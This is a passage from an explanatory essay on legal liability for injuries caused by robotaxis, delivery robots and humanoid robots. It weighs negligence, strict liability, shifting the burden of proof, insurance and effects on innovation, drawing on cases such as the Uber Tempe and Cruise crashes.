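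The manufacturer should keep spending on research until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm. Residual liability leads it to do so, because the manufacturer pays for all the harm that remains when everyone else is careful. In the model by Guerra and colleagues, the best amount to spend on research equals the expected harm that remains, and if people use a robot four times as much, the best amount doubles. Both results follow from the simple form of the equation, which they chose partly because it is easy to work with. Real research is unlikely to follow this pattern so neatly.

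Operators have a reason to be careful, since carelessness would make them liable, but they have no reason to limit how much they use the robot. Guerra and colleagues would fix this by letting manufacturers charge for each mile or hour of use. If a college paid the manufacturer of its delivery robots a fee equal to the expected cost of injuries per mile, it would send out fewer robots when the deliveries weren't worth the risk. The fee would fall as the robots became safer, so a manufacturer with better software could charge less. Pedestrians may still spend too much time near the robots under this model, since they have no contract with anyone. That seems a minor problem on a campus where people have to walk anyway.

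Unlike Shavell's payments to the state, this rule compensates victims and so gives them a reason to sue. Its main weakness is that it depends on a human operator. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous machines. For a robotaxi with nobody in control, the rule would become strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defense if the victim was careless.

The rule could also excuse manufacturers too easily when someone else was careless. Applied literally, it would have made George McGee, the distracted driver in the Florida case, solely liable, and Tesla would have had little reason to make Autopilot brake for inattentive drivers. This doesn't matter in the model, where operators always respond to the threat of liability by being careful. Some real operators don't, so ordinary product liability would have to remain available for designs that made their carelessness more dangerous.

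The question is more complicated when a robot runs on another firm's AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies companies that build products on a model they buy from a provider. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to want more safety, but lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. In one case the two effects cancel out and the provider raises its fees. The paper does not deal with robots specifically, but it suggests that suing the model's developer instead of the robot's manufacturer might affect the model's price more than the robot's safety.

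### Evidence from other products

These models predict how companies would behave if they responded rationally to the cost of claims, but the evidence on how companies do respond is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, reviews research on product liability and reports that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. Liability can also either increase or reduce innovation, and a moderate increase in liability can have a different effect from a large one. Competition can also make products less safe.

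One possible reason is that lawsuits influence companies in ways other than making them pay. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2019 book in which Brian Fitzpatrick reports that several studies have found that the risk to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it may lose in court. The studies Ramakrishnan lists with the quotation concern corporate crime and fraud, so they are weak evidence about accidents. He also cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 research on car recalls, which found that lawyers for injured people had helped to start some recalls by doing their own investigations of the cars.

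This evidence could favor negligence, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has more reason to find out what the company knew. Under strict liability, the lawyers in the Florida Tesla case could have shown that the car hit the victims and then argued about damages, without a long search for the car's data. But plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would still have a reason to look for misconduct. A company that had to pay for every injury would also have more reason to investigate its own machines. Nobody has measured how these effects compare for robots.

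Evidence on autonomous machines is especially thin because the United States has no fleet operating under broad strict liability to compare with other fleets. Waymo achieved its safety record under negligence and product liability, so a company can invest heavily in safety without strict liability. It may do so to win customers, to keep regulators' permission to operate, or to avoid the bad publicity Cruise received after its accident in San Francisco. Waymo's record does not show whether it would have invested more under strict liability, or whether a less cautious company would have followed its example.

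A comparison with Germany, where the keeper of a driverless car is liable without fault, might eventually help show whether strict liability increases spending on safety. Researchers would need to know what each company spends on precautions and allow for differences in roads, safety regulation and health insurance. Crash rates would be easier to compare, but they also depend on how good the technology was to begin with.

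## Can fault or a defect be proved?

Negligence and product liability work as intended only if victims can prove carelessness or a defect when either existed. Many scholars doubt that victims can prove this when a machine runs on learned software. Abraham and Rabin, for example, fear that lawsuits over driverless cars would depend on obscure differences between algorithms and become "needlessly contentious and costly".

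Engineers write conventional software as explicit instructions, so an expert can search for the faulty one. Learned software picks up patterns from many examples and stores them as numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "stop for people". Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that such software learns which things tend to occur together, not what causes what, so it can fail to recognize an object in unfamiliar light or against a new background. They argue that an expert might be unable to prove fault or a defect even if the company handed over its documents, training data and logs. But their cases, such as those involving delivery drones, are hypothetical, so they don't establish how often proof would fail.

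Someone like Trudy Perez would face three separate difficulties:

- Explaining the decision: she may not be able to find out why the software put the robot into reverse.
- Obtaining the data: Starship, not Perez, has the robot's sensor records and the remote operator's commands.
- Paying experts: even with the records, she would need someone to interpret them for a jury.

The only difficulty in proving fault or a defect that comes from learned software is explaining the software's behavior. People injured by drugs or ordinary cars also depend on the company's records and on expensive witnesses.

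### Judging what the machine did

Casey answers the opacity argument by comparing software with the human brain. Nobody can trace a driver's mistake through the brain either, so courts compare what the driver did with traffic laws and other rules of thumb. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is probably overblown for self-driving cars, because courts already judge car designs by the maker's policies, its decision to release the car and its crash record, and could do the same here.

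Abraham and Sharkey take much the same view of black-box problems. Their view does not fully answer the argument in Abraham's earlier article with Rabin, because a case that a court can decide may still cost more to litigate than the injury is worth.

A log showing that a robotaxi ran a red light would probably be enough to prove fault under Koopman and Widen's driver standard. Under the company standard, the same log would show that the car drove badly, but not that the company was careless, since a careful company can miss a rare flaw. An injured cyclist would still have to connect the car's mistake to the company's conduct.

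To show that courts can manage, Casey cites California, where companies reported at least 120 collisions involving automated vehicles between 2014 and September 2018. The car was driving itself in 86 of them and, according to the reports, was at fault in only two. None of the 86 went to trial. This suggests that logs are enough to settle many ordinary collisions, especially when a human driver runs into a stationary car. But a lack of trials can also mean that the claims were too small to be worth bringing, and in Nilsson's case the two sides disagreed about fault.

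### Inferring fault from the accident

Courts have long let victims prove negligence by inference when they cannot show exactly what went wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not show what had happened inside. The English court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The victim must show that such accidents usually result from negligence and that the defendant was probably responsible. In most American states, the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to. In a few, the defendant has to rebut the inference.

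In product liability, the malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of the specific flaw, if other causes are unlikely.

In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by a Toyota driver named St. John, who said her Camry had kept accelerating while she braked. She could not identify a precise flaw in the software. Casey treats the Toyota litigation as proof that courts can infer a defect in a complex machine. Inference did let St. John's claim proceed without an explanation of the flaw, but the judge relied on a good deal of expert evidence as well as her testimony, so she still had the expense of experts.

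Casey proposes "robot ipsa loquitur", which would combine res ipsa loquitur with the robot's logs. Investigators would first check the logs for human error. If they found none, they would infer that the robot was at fault, and the company could try to prove otherwise. This goes further than *Byrne*, because barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, whereas Casey accepts that some robot accidents are nobody's fault. If the absence of human error were enough, companies would have to disprove fault in the accidents that make up the residual risk.

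Perez's case would suit the ordinary rule for inferring a defect, because a delivery robot should not back into someone walking behind it. Starship would reply that she or a third party caused the accident, and the best evidence of the cause is probably in Starship's own records. Inference helps less when a vehicle faces a difficult choice. If a car swerves around a fallen branch and clips a cyclist, jurors would probably need an expert to tell them whether the car had malfunctioned.

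### Moving the burden to the company

Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, which would bring the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. He suggests two definitions of a malfunction: the system did something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or it violated a clear expectation of safety. He has general-purpose models in mind, but a robot that drives into a pedestrian on a sidewalk would easily meet the second definition.

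He thinks victims of such failures could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually, but he worries that the expense makes their claims worth less. Suppose an injury is worth $100,000, the victim has an even chance of winning, and an expert costs $40,000. The claim is worth about $10,000 to her, and the company can settle it cheaply. If she could go to the jury without the expert and her chances stayed the same, the claim would be worth $50,000. In practice, the company would probably hire its own expert, and she might need one to reply.

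Independent experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many frontier AI specialists outside the leading developers used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. This is probably a smaller problem for cars, where accident reconstruction is an established profession, than for a humanoid robot that runs on a frontier model.

A stronger version of the proposal would reverse the burden of proof, so the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The European Union's new directive does something similar for defects in some situations.

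| Rule | What the victim must show | If the evidence is evenly balanced on fault or defect | If the company proves it took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A careless act or omission | Victim loses | Company wins |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* in most states | An accident that usually results from negligence, probably the defendant's | Victim loses | Company wins |
| Malfunction doctrine in product liability | A failure that usually results from a defect | Victim loses | Company can still lose |
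| Reversed burden in negligence | A clear malfunction | Victim wins | Company wins |
| Strict liability | That the machine caused the injury | Victim wins | Company pays |

The inference rules get a victim's case to the jury, but she still has to persuade it. Reversing the burden of proof comes much closer to strict liability, because the company then avoids liability only for accidents where it can prove it took care. There may be many of these for a company with thorough test records and few for one without them.

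Even if Perez proves that Starship tested its reversing software too little, Perez must also show that better testing would have prevented this accident, and the software's opacity makes that harder. Weil cites this difficulty in arguing for strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation. In one well-known ruling, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

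### Two crashes and their records

Investigators can reconstruct a great deal about a crash, as they did after an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe in 2018. The car had detected her in time to stop but, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the software reclassified her several times. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software did not register that she was moving into the car's path.

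Some of the strongest evidence of carelessness, such as Uber's decision to disable the automatic braking, concerned the company's conduct, which a jury could understand without knowing how machine learning works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the testing unit had no formal safety plan.

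But the full account came from a federal agency 20 months after the crash. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, so no court considered whether the evidence proved negligence or a defect. Federal law bars the use of NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but not investigators' factual reports, so a plaintiff could probably have used much of the data in documents such as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

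Partial evidence misled the police. Casey recounts that after Uber released a dark, low-quality dashcam video, Tempe's police chief concluded that no human could have reacted in time. The video did not show what the car's lidar had detected, and a family with no other evidence might have thought it had no case.

In the Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, the main problem was access to the evidence. Cruise had data showing that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first. The day after the crash, its staff tried to play the video for officials over a poor internet connection but did not tell them about the dragging. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting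 a false report.

The missing part of the story mattered most to a claim against Cruise, since the human driver had caused the first impact. Even under strict liability, the pedestrian would have needed the data to show which injuries the robotaxi caused. Officials could demand the full video and suspend the company's permits, whereas an injured person usually has to sue to get records, and even then may struggle, as the plaintiffs did in the Benavides case. Casey expects companies to keep careful records because most of the records will show that someone else was at fault, but this gives a company no reason to share the recordings that show its own mistakes.

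### Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating risks, because both sides can use test results in court. A company can use tests of its robots to show that it was careful. But the tests may also help a victim prove what caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

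Suppose a delivery company suspects that its robots sometimes reverse without checking behind them. If they do, the flaw will cause $1 million of injuries. Investigating would cost $50,000, and a complete fix another $300,000. If the company never investigates, victims have a 20% chance of proving negligence. If it investigates and does nothing, they have a 90% chance. If the burden of proof is reversed, the company must persuade a jury that it acted reasonably. It has a 20% chance of doing so if it never investigated, and no chance if it ignored its findings. The figures are invented and leave out punitive damages. The table shows the company's expected cost if the flaw exists.

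| Rule | Does not investigate | Investigates but does not fix | Investigates and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $950,000 | $350,000 |
| Negligence with the burden reversed | $800,000 | $1,050,000 | $350,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $350,000 |

Under ordinary negligence, the company saves money by not looking for flaws. Strict liability removes that advantage because ignorance is no defense, and reversing the burden of proof works nearly as well. Ordinary negligence would also give the right result if victims of an uninvestigated flaw had more than a 35% chance of winning. Letting juries infer negligence, or treating the failure to test as careless in itself, could raise their chances that far.

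Ramakrishnan is less optimistic, calling strict liability a partial cure at most. Evidence of misconduct would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. And if victims had to prove only causation, companies would have more reason to avoid creating evidence of causation. His example is a developer that releases a model for anyone to download, partly because victims of a later cyberattack could not easily show which model the attacker had used.

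This objection is weaker for robots, because a pedestrian usually knows what hit her. Strict liability would therefore probably encourage robot companies to investigate, but it would do less to make them disclose what they found. A company that discovered a flaw could still expect more claims, and perhaps the loss of its permits, if the public learned of it. The Cruise crash also shows that causation is not always obvious even when a machine hits someone, and that a company may leave out the facts that would establish it.

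Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that cause harm and then fail to investigate it, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. He doubts that these changes would be enough for frontier AI without regulation. For robotaxis, federal regulators can already penalize companies that leave important facts out of their crash reports, as NHTSA did with Cruise. Delivery robots generally fall outside those rules, so someone like Perez may have to sue to find out what the company knows.

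## Who pays, and would the cost slow safer machines?

If strict liability applied to Starship, the company would insure against injuries like Trudy Perez's, or set money aside for them, and charge more for deliveries. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* compares this to selling every customer a small insurance policy with the product. If, to use invented figures, robots injured one person per million deliveries and each injury cost $100,000, each delivery would cost ten cents more, before legal expenses. Whether that is good value depends partly on how much insurance the injured people already have.

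### Paying twice for the same injury

Most Americans hold first-party insurance, which covers a person's own losses. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that about 85% had health insurance in 2007 and 78% of families had life insurance. Geistfeld bases his objection to broad strict liability on this coverage. A company's liability insurer often pays hospital bills that the victim's health insurer would have covered. People can't drop their health insurance in response, because they still need it for illness and other accidents. They therefore pay for the same risk twice, through their premiums and through product prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could make people safer and still leave them worse off.

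Health insurers can reduce the overlap by reclaiming money from the victim's award. If an insurer has paid the whole of a $100,000 loss and the company settles for $75,000, the insurer can keep the entire settlement. That should lower everyone's health premiums, but the money has then gone through both health insurance and the liability system, and the liability system is expensive. Polinsky and Shavell cite a survey in which victims received only 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid, and conclude that delivering a dollar to a victim costs about a dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

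Suppose the people of a town are both passengers in its robotaxis and pedestrians on the same streets. Accidents that are nobody's fault cost them $10 million a year in medical bills and lost wages. Their own insurance pays for all of it, at a cost of $1.20 for each dollar of benefits. Under strict liability, the robotaxi company improves its software and the losses fall to $8 million. The company pays the victims, and their insurers recover the benefits they paid but not their handling costs. The table compares lawsuits, which cost $2 for each dollar victims receive, with a fund that costs $1.20. All the figures except the $2 are invented.

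| | Negligence | Strict liability through lawsuits | Strict liability through a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident losses | $10 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Cost to residents in insurance premiums | $12 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Cost to residents in fares | $0 | $16 million | $9.6 million |
| Total cost to residents | $12 million | $17.6 million | $11.2 million |

With lawsuits, strict liability prevents a fifth of the losses but costs the town $5.6 million more than negligence does. To break even, it would have to prevent about 45% of the losses with lawsuits but only about 14% with the fund. Geistfeld's argument therefore seems much stronger against a rule that victims enforce in court than against a compensation scheme like Logue's, in which an agency decides claims.

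The example leaves out negligence lawsuits, which are also expensive, and assumes that everyone is fully insured. Only about a third of workers had disability insurance when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, so the overlap is mainly in medical bills. Many injured people have no other cover for lost wages.

Even so, the extra compensation can cost more than it is worth. Polinsky and Shavell consider a person with $200,000 who has a 1% chance of losing $100,000. They estimate that this person would pay up to $1,481 for insurance against the first $60,000 of the loss, but only $499 for compensation covering the other $40,000, because the insurance has already met the most urgent needs. The expected cost of that compensation is $400, so it is worth buying at that price, but not if legal expenses double the price to $800.

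This reasoning works for customers, who pay for their own compensation through the price. Perez bought nothing from Starship, so if the students who order lunch paid for her lost wages, she would benefit without bearing the cost. A pedestrian who often rides in robotaxis would bear part of the cost through fares.

### Why health insurers don't price the risk

Logue answers the insurance objection by arguing that first-party insurance gives people no reason to choose safer products, a point that goes back to his early work with Jon Hanson. Their 1990 paper, *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, drew on insurance policies and interviews with people in the industry, and found that insurers made almost no attempt to charge people according to what they bought. The few exceptions included smoking, hang gliding and scuba diving below 40 feet.

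Hanson and Logue give two practical reasons:

- An insurer that paid to find out which lawnmowers were dangerous would reveal the answer by offering a discount on the safer model, and its competitors could copy the discount for nothing.
- An insurer can't watch what its customers do. If canned tuna caused ten cents of harm per can, someone who planned to eat 100 cans would owe another $10, and would have a good reason to say they disliked tuna. The manufacturer could simply add ten cents to the price.

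As with the tuna, a health insurer does not know how often its members ride in robotaxis or with which company, but the company can include the cost of the risk in each fare. Since 2014, federal law has also barred health insurers in the individual and small-group markets from charging more for risky purchases other than tobacco. Hanson and Logue acknowledge that car insurance is different because car insurers sort their customers by risk.

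Health insurance doesn't cover pain, and Polinsky and Shavell note that about half of tort awards are for losses of this kind. A fully insured passenger therefore still has a strong reason to avoid a dangerous taxi, if they know which taxis are dangerous.

The choice between Geistfeld's and Logue's positions depends on whether making companies pay for all injuries would reduce injuries enough to justify the extra cost of sending the money through the companies. Nobody has measured that reduction for autonomous machines.

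Evidence from older products suggests that liability's effect on safety could be small. Polinsky and Shavell describe research by John Graham, who found that product liability had essentially no effect on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies, including one of the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Graham found that carmakers responded mainly to regulators and damage to their reputations, though lawsuits may have sped up some changes. But these studies concern liability for defects, and many of the victims were customers, who can buy from another company. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when the people a company injures are strangers, as most people hurt by a delivery robot would be.

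### Companies that cannot pay

Liability only influences companies that have something to lose. Suppose a startup with $2 million in assets runs delivery robots that have a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million accident. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the company would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, so it expects to lose only $20,000 a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

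This weakens strict liability more than negligence. If a better braking system cost $15,000 a year and halved the risk, preventing $100,000 of expected harm, a court would expect a reasonable company to buy it. Under strict liability, the startup would save only $10,000 by buying the system, so it would not. Under negligence, buying it would remove the startup's liability altogether, saving $20,000, so it would. Imposing strict liability on small robot companies without requiring them to carry insurance could therefore lead them to use worse brakes than they would under negligence.

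Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the startup had to carry $20 million of cover, a premium that reflected the risk would fall by about $100,000 once its robots had the better brakes. This works only if the insurer can tell which brakes the robots have.

Current minimums are well below $20 million:

- **Robotaxis:** California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Florida requires $1 million of cover for driverless ride services. Large operators generally carry more than the law demands, and Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* describes fleets with multimillion-dollar cover.
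- **Delivery robots:** Florida and Texas set the same $100,000 minimum as Arizona.
- **Humanoid robots:** There appears to be no specific minimum in any state. A victim would depend on the maker's general business insurance or the owner's home insurance, if either covered the accident.

Ordinary policies may not keep covering such accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some AI losses and exclude others, while older policies that never mention AI may cover still others by default. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when businesses renew their policies. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*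 (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that such fears are exaggerated. It predicts that AI-specific insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, which went from a tiny product to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about robotaxis, because insurers can already study hundreds of millions of miles of crash data. Insurers have no comparable record for humanoids. If the law required each humanoid company to carry $20 million of insurance and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban.

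A legislature could also cap liability or set up a common fund for accidents that a company can't pay for. A cap would make the risk easier to insure but, as Weil objects, would leave the public with the largest losses. A fund would pay victims even after a company had gone bankrupt. Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes law professor Tracy Hresko Pearl's proposal, modeled on the federal program for vaccine injuries, that NHTSA handle claims and pay them from manufacturers' contributions. To encourage safety, a fund would have to charge dangerous companies more, as Abraham and Rabin's fund eventually would, and charge them in advance, because a bankrupt company can't pay later.

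### What liability has done to innovation

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability can encourage product research as well as discourage it. In a 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared the liability costs of American manufacturers in the early 1980s with their research spending. Product research increased with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but decreased when they were very high. At the average liability cost in the sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. Companies apparently invested in safer designs until the expected claims grew so large that they preferred to leave the market.

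Medical implants show that very high liability can reduce innovation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them, after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technology before and after the liability risk rose. Implant patents fell sharply by comparison, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers earned so little from implants that even a small chance of a large award outweighed the profit. In 1998 Congress shielded most of them from such suits.

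Many robots use parts from companies in a similar position, such as a sensor maker that earns a few dollars from each robot. This counts against Vladeck's proposal to make component suppliers jointly liable with the carmaker. Placing liability only on the company whose name is on the machine would carry less of this risk, provided that company could pay.

Other studies of medical devices have mixed findings. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that device companies introduced fewer new products after lawsuits, but their patenting did not slow, and the lawsuits seemed to lead them to develop safer devices. Crotti (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?*, reports an earlier finding by Galasso and Luo that device patents fell by 14% in states that had limited malpractice liability. One likely reason is that doctors who are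 less afraid of lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. If the same is true of robots, making a warehouse or a college liable for its robots' accidents could increase demand for safer robots.

### Small planes before and after 1994

Critics of liability often cite the small aircraft industry. Works in Progress' *Planes, Claims and Automobiles* quotes the claim that product liability lawsuits "strangled" it. Manufacturers' product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to research that Polinsky and Shavell cite. American shipments fell from nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

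In 1994 Congress barred product liability suits against manufacturers over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites a government finding that typical manufacturers went from as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna, Beech and Piper returned to the market, and production rose substantially. The timing suggests that liability had held the industry back, though the recession of the early 1980s had also hurt sales, and the economy was growing again by 1994.

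Helland and Tabarrok also studied safety, using a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane when it turns 18, so any change in accidents at that age should come from the owners and pilots, who could no longer sue. In a rough first estimate, the chance of an accident fell by 38% for planes over 18 years old compared with newer ones. Owners flew the older planes less, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

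This is good evidence that the right to sue made pilots a little less careful, but it can't show whether liability made manufacturers design safer planes, because the study holds the design constant. Robotaxi passengers have no controls, so they couldn't become less careful in the way the pilots did. The result is more relevant to household humanoids, whose owners can decide, for example, whether to let one carry hot oil near a toddler.

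Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study in which Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict product liability increased the accident rate for small planes. It made new planes more expensive, so people kept flying older and more dangerous ones. If strict liability raised robotaxi fares, it could similarly keep people in human-driven cars.

But aircraft manufacturers were exposed to lawsuits for an unusually long time. Before 1994, someone could sue over a plane built in the 1930s, and the average small plane is more than 24 years old. A robotaxi company keeps its cars for a few years, maintains them itself and updates their software, so it can estimate its future claims much more easily.

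A different rule could discourage safety features more directly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that developers often write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". If courts treat every departure from the developer's intent as a malfunction, the developer is strictly liable for any crash, however good the system is. He calls this a "perfection tax". A carmaker that added automatic braking could face claims that a carmaker without it would avoid. A rule that made both companies pay for every injury their cars caused would not discourage automatic braking, because the carmaker would pay with or without it, and less often with it.

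### Would delay cost lives?

If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, slowing their adoption means more people get hurt. *Torts of the Future* (2020), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, cites a 2013 estimate that self-driving cars would save 1,000 lives a year if they made up 10% of cars on American roads, and 22,000 at 90%. The estimate's assumptions predate driverless taxi services, but Waymo's record has since made it more plausible that self-driving cars would save lives.

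The number of people hurt by a delay in adopting safer cars depends on how much strict liability would raise fares. Waymo's cars have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.8 for human drivers. If each crash cost $100,000 in compensation and another $100,000 in expenses, paying for all of them would cost Waymo less than 14 cents a mile, and it already pays some of that. This is a small part of a taxi fare, though a few very large awards could raise the cost.

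If the higher fares cut 100 million driverless miles by 5% and people drove those miles themselves, there would be about 15 more injury crashes. The robotaxis would have about 64 in their remaining miles, so strict liability would have to prevent nearly a quarter of those to offset the increase. It might not, particularly if the company was already working hard on safety. It would have to prevent fewer if some of the lost trips went by train or never took place, and the problem would largely disappear if human drivers were strictly liable too.

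The main reply is that it would be unfair for a careful robotaxi company not to pay, because the people its cars hit would be helping to keep fares low for everyone else. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, argues that those who benefit from an enterprise should share the cost of its accidents. In the example, each rider would save less than 14 cents a mile, while one person would bear a $100,000 loss. If the public wants more driverless miles because they save lives, taxpayers could subsidize them, as Shavell suggests. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog says industry efforts to limit liability are like seeking a government bailout.

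The reply is weaker where victims have health insurance, because everyone who pays premiums shares the medical bills. It is strongest for lost wages and pain, which often fall on the victim alone. A legislature could address both concerns by making companies pay for lost wages and pain through a fund and leaving medical bills to health insurers. That would avoid much of the duplication that worries Geistfeld, but companies would have less reason to prevent injuries whose main cost was treatment.

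The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2024) would instead vary the rules by technology, easing them for demonstrably safer ones, such as future driverless cars, and imposing strict liability for some other AI harms. The argument from lives saved depends heavily on what a machine replaces. A robotaxi often replaces a more dangerous human driver. A delivery robot on a campus may replace a car or scooter, but it often replaces only a student's walk to the cafeteria, in which case slowing its spread would prevent injuries without causing more deaths.
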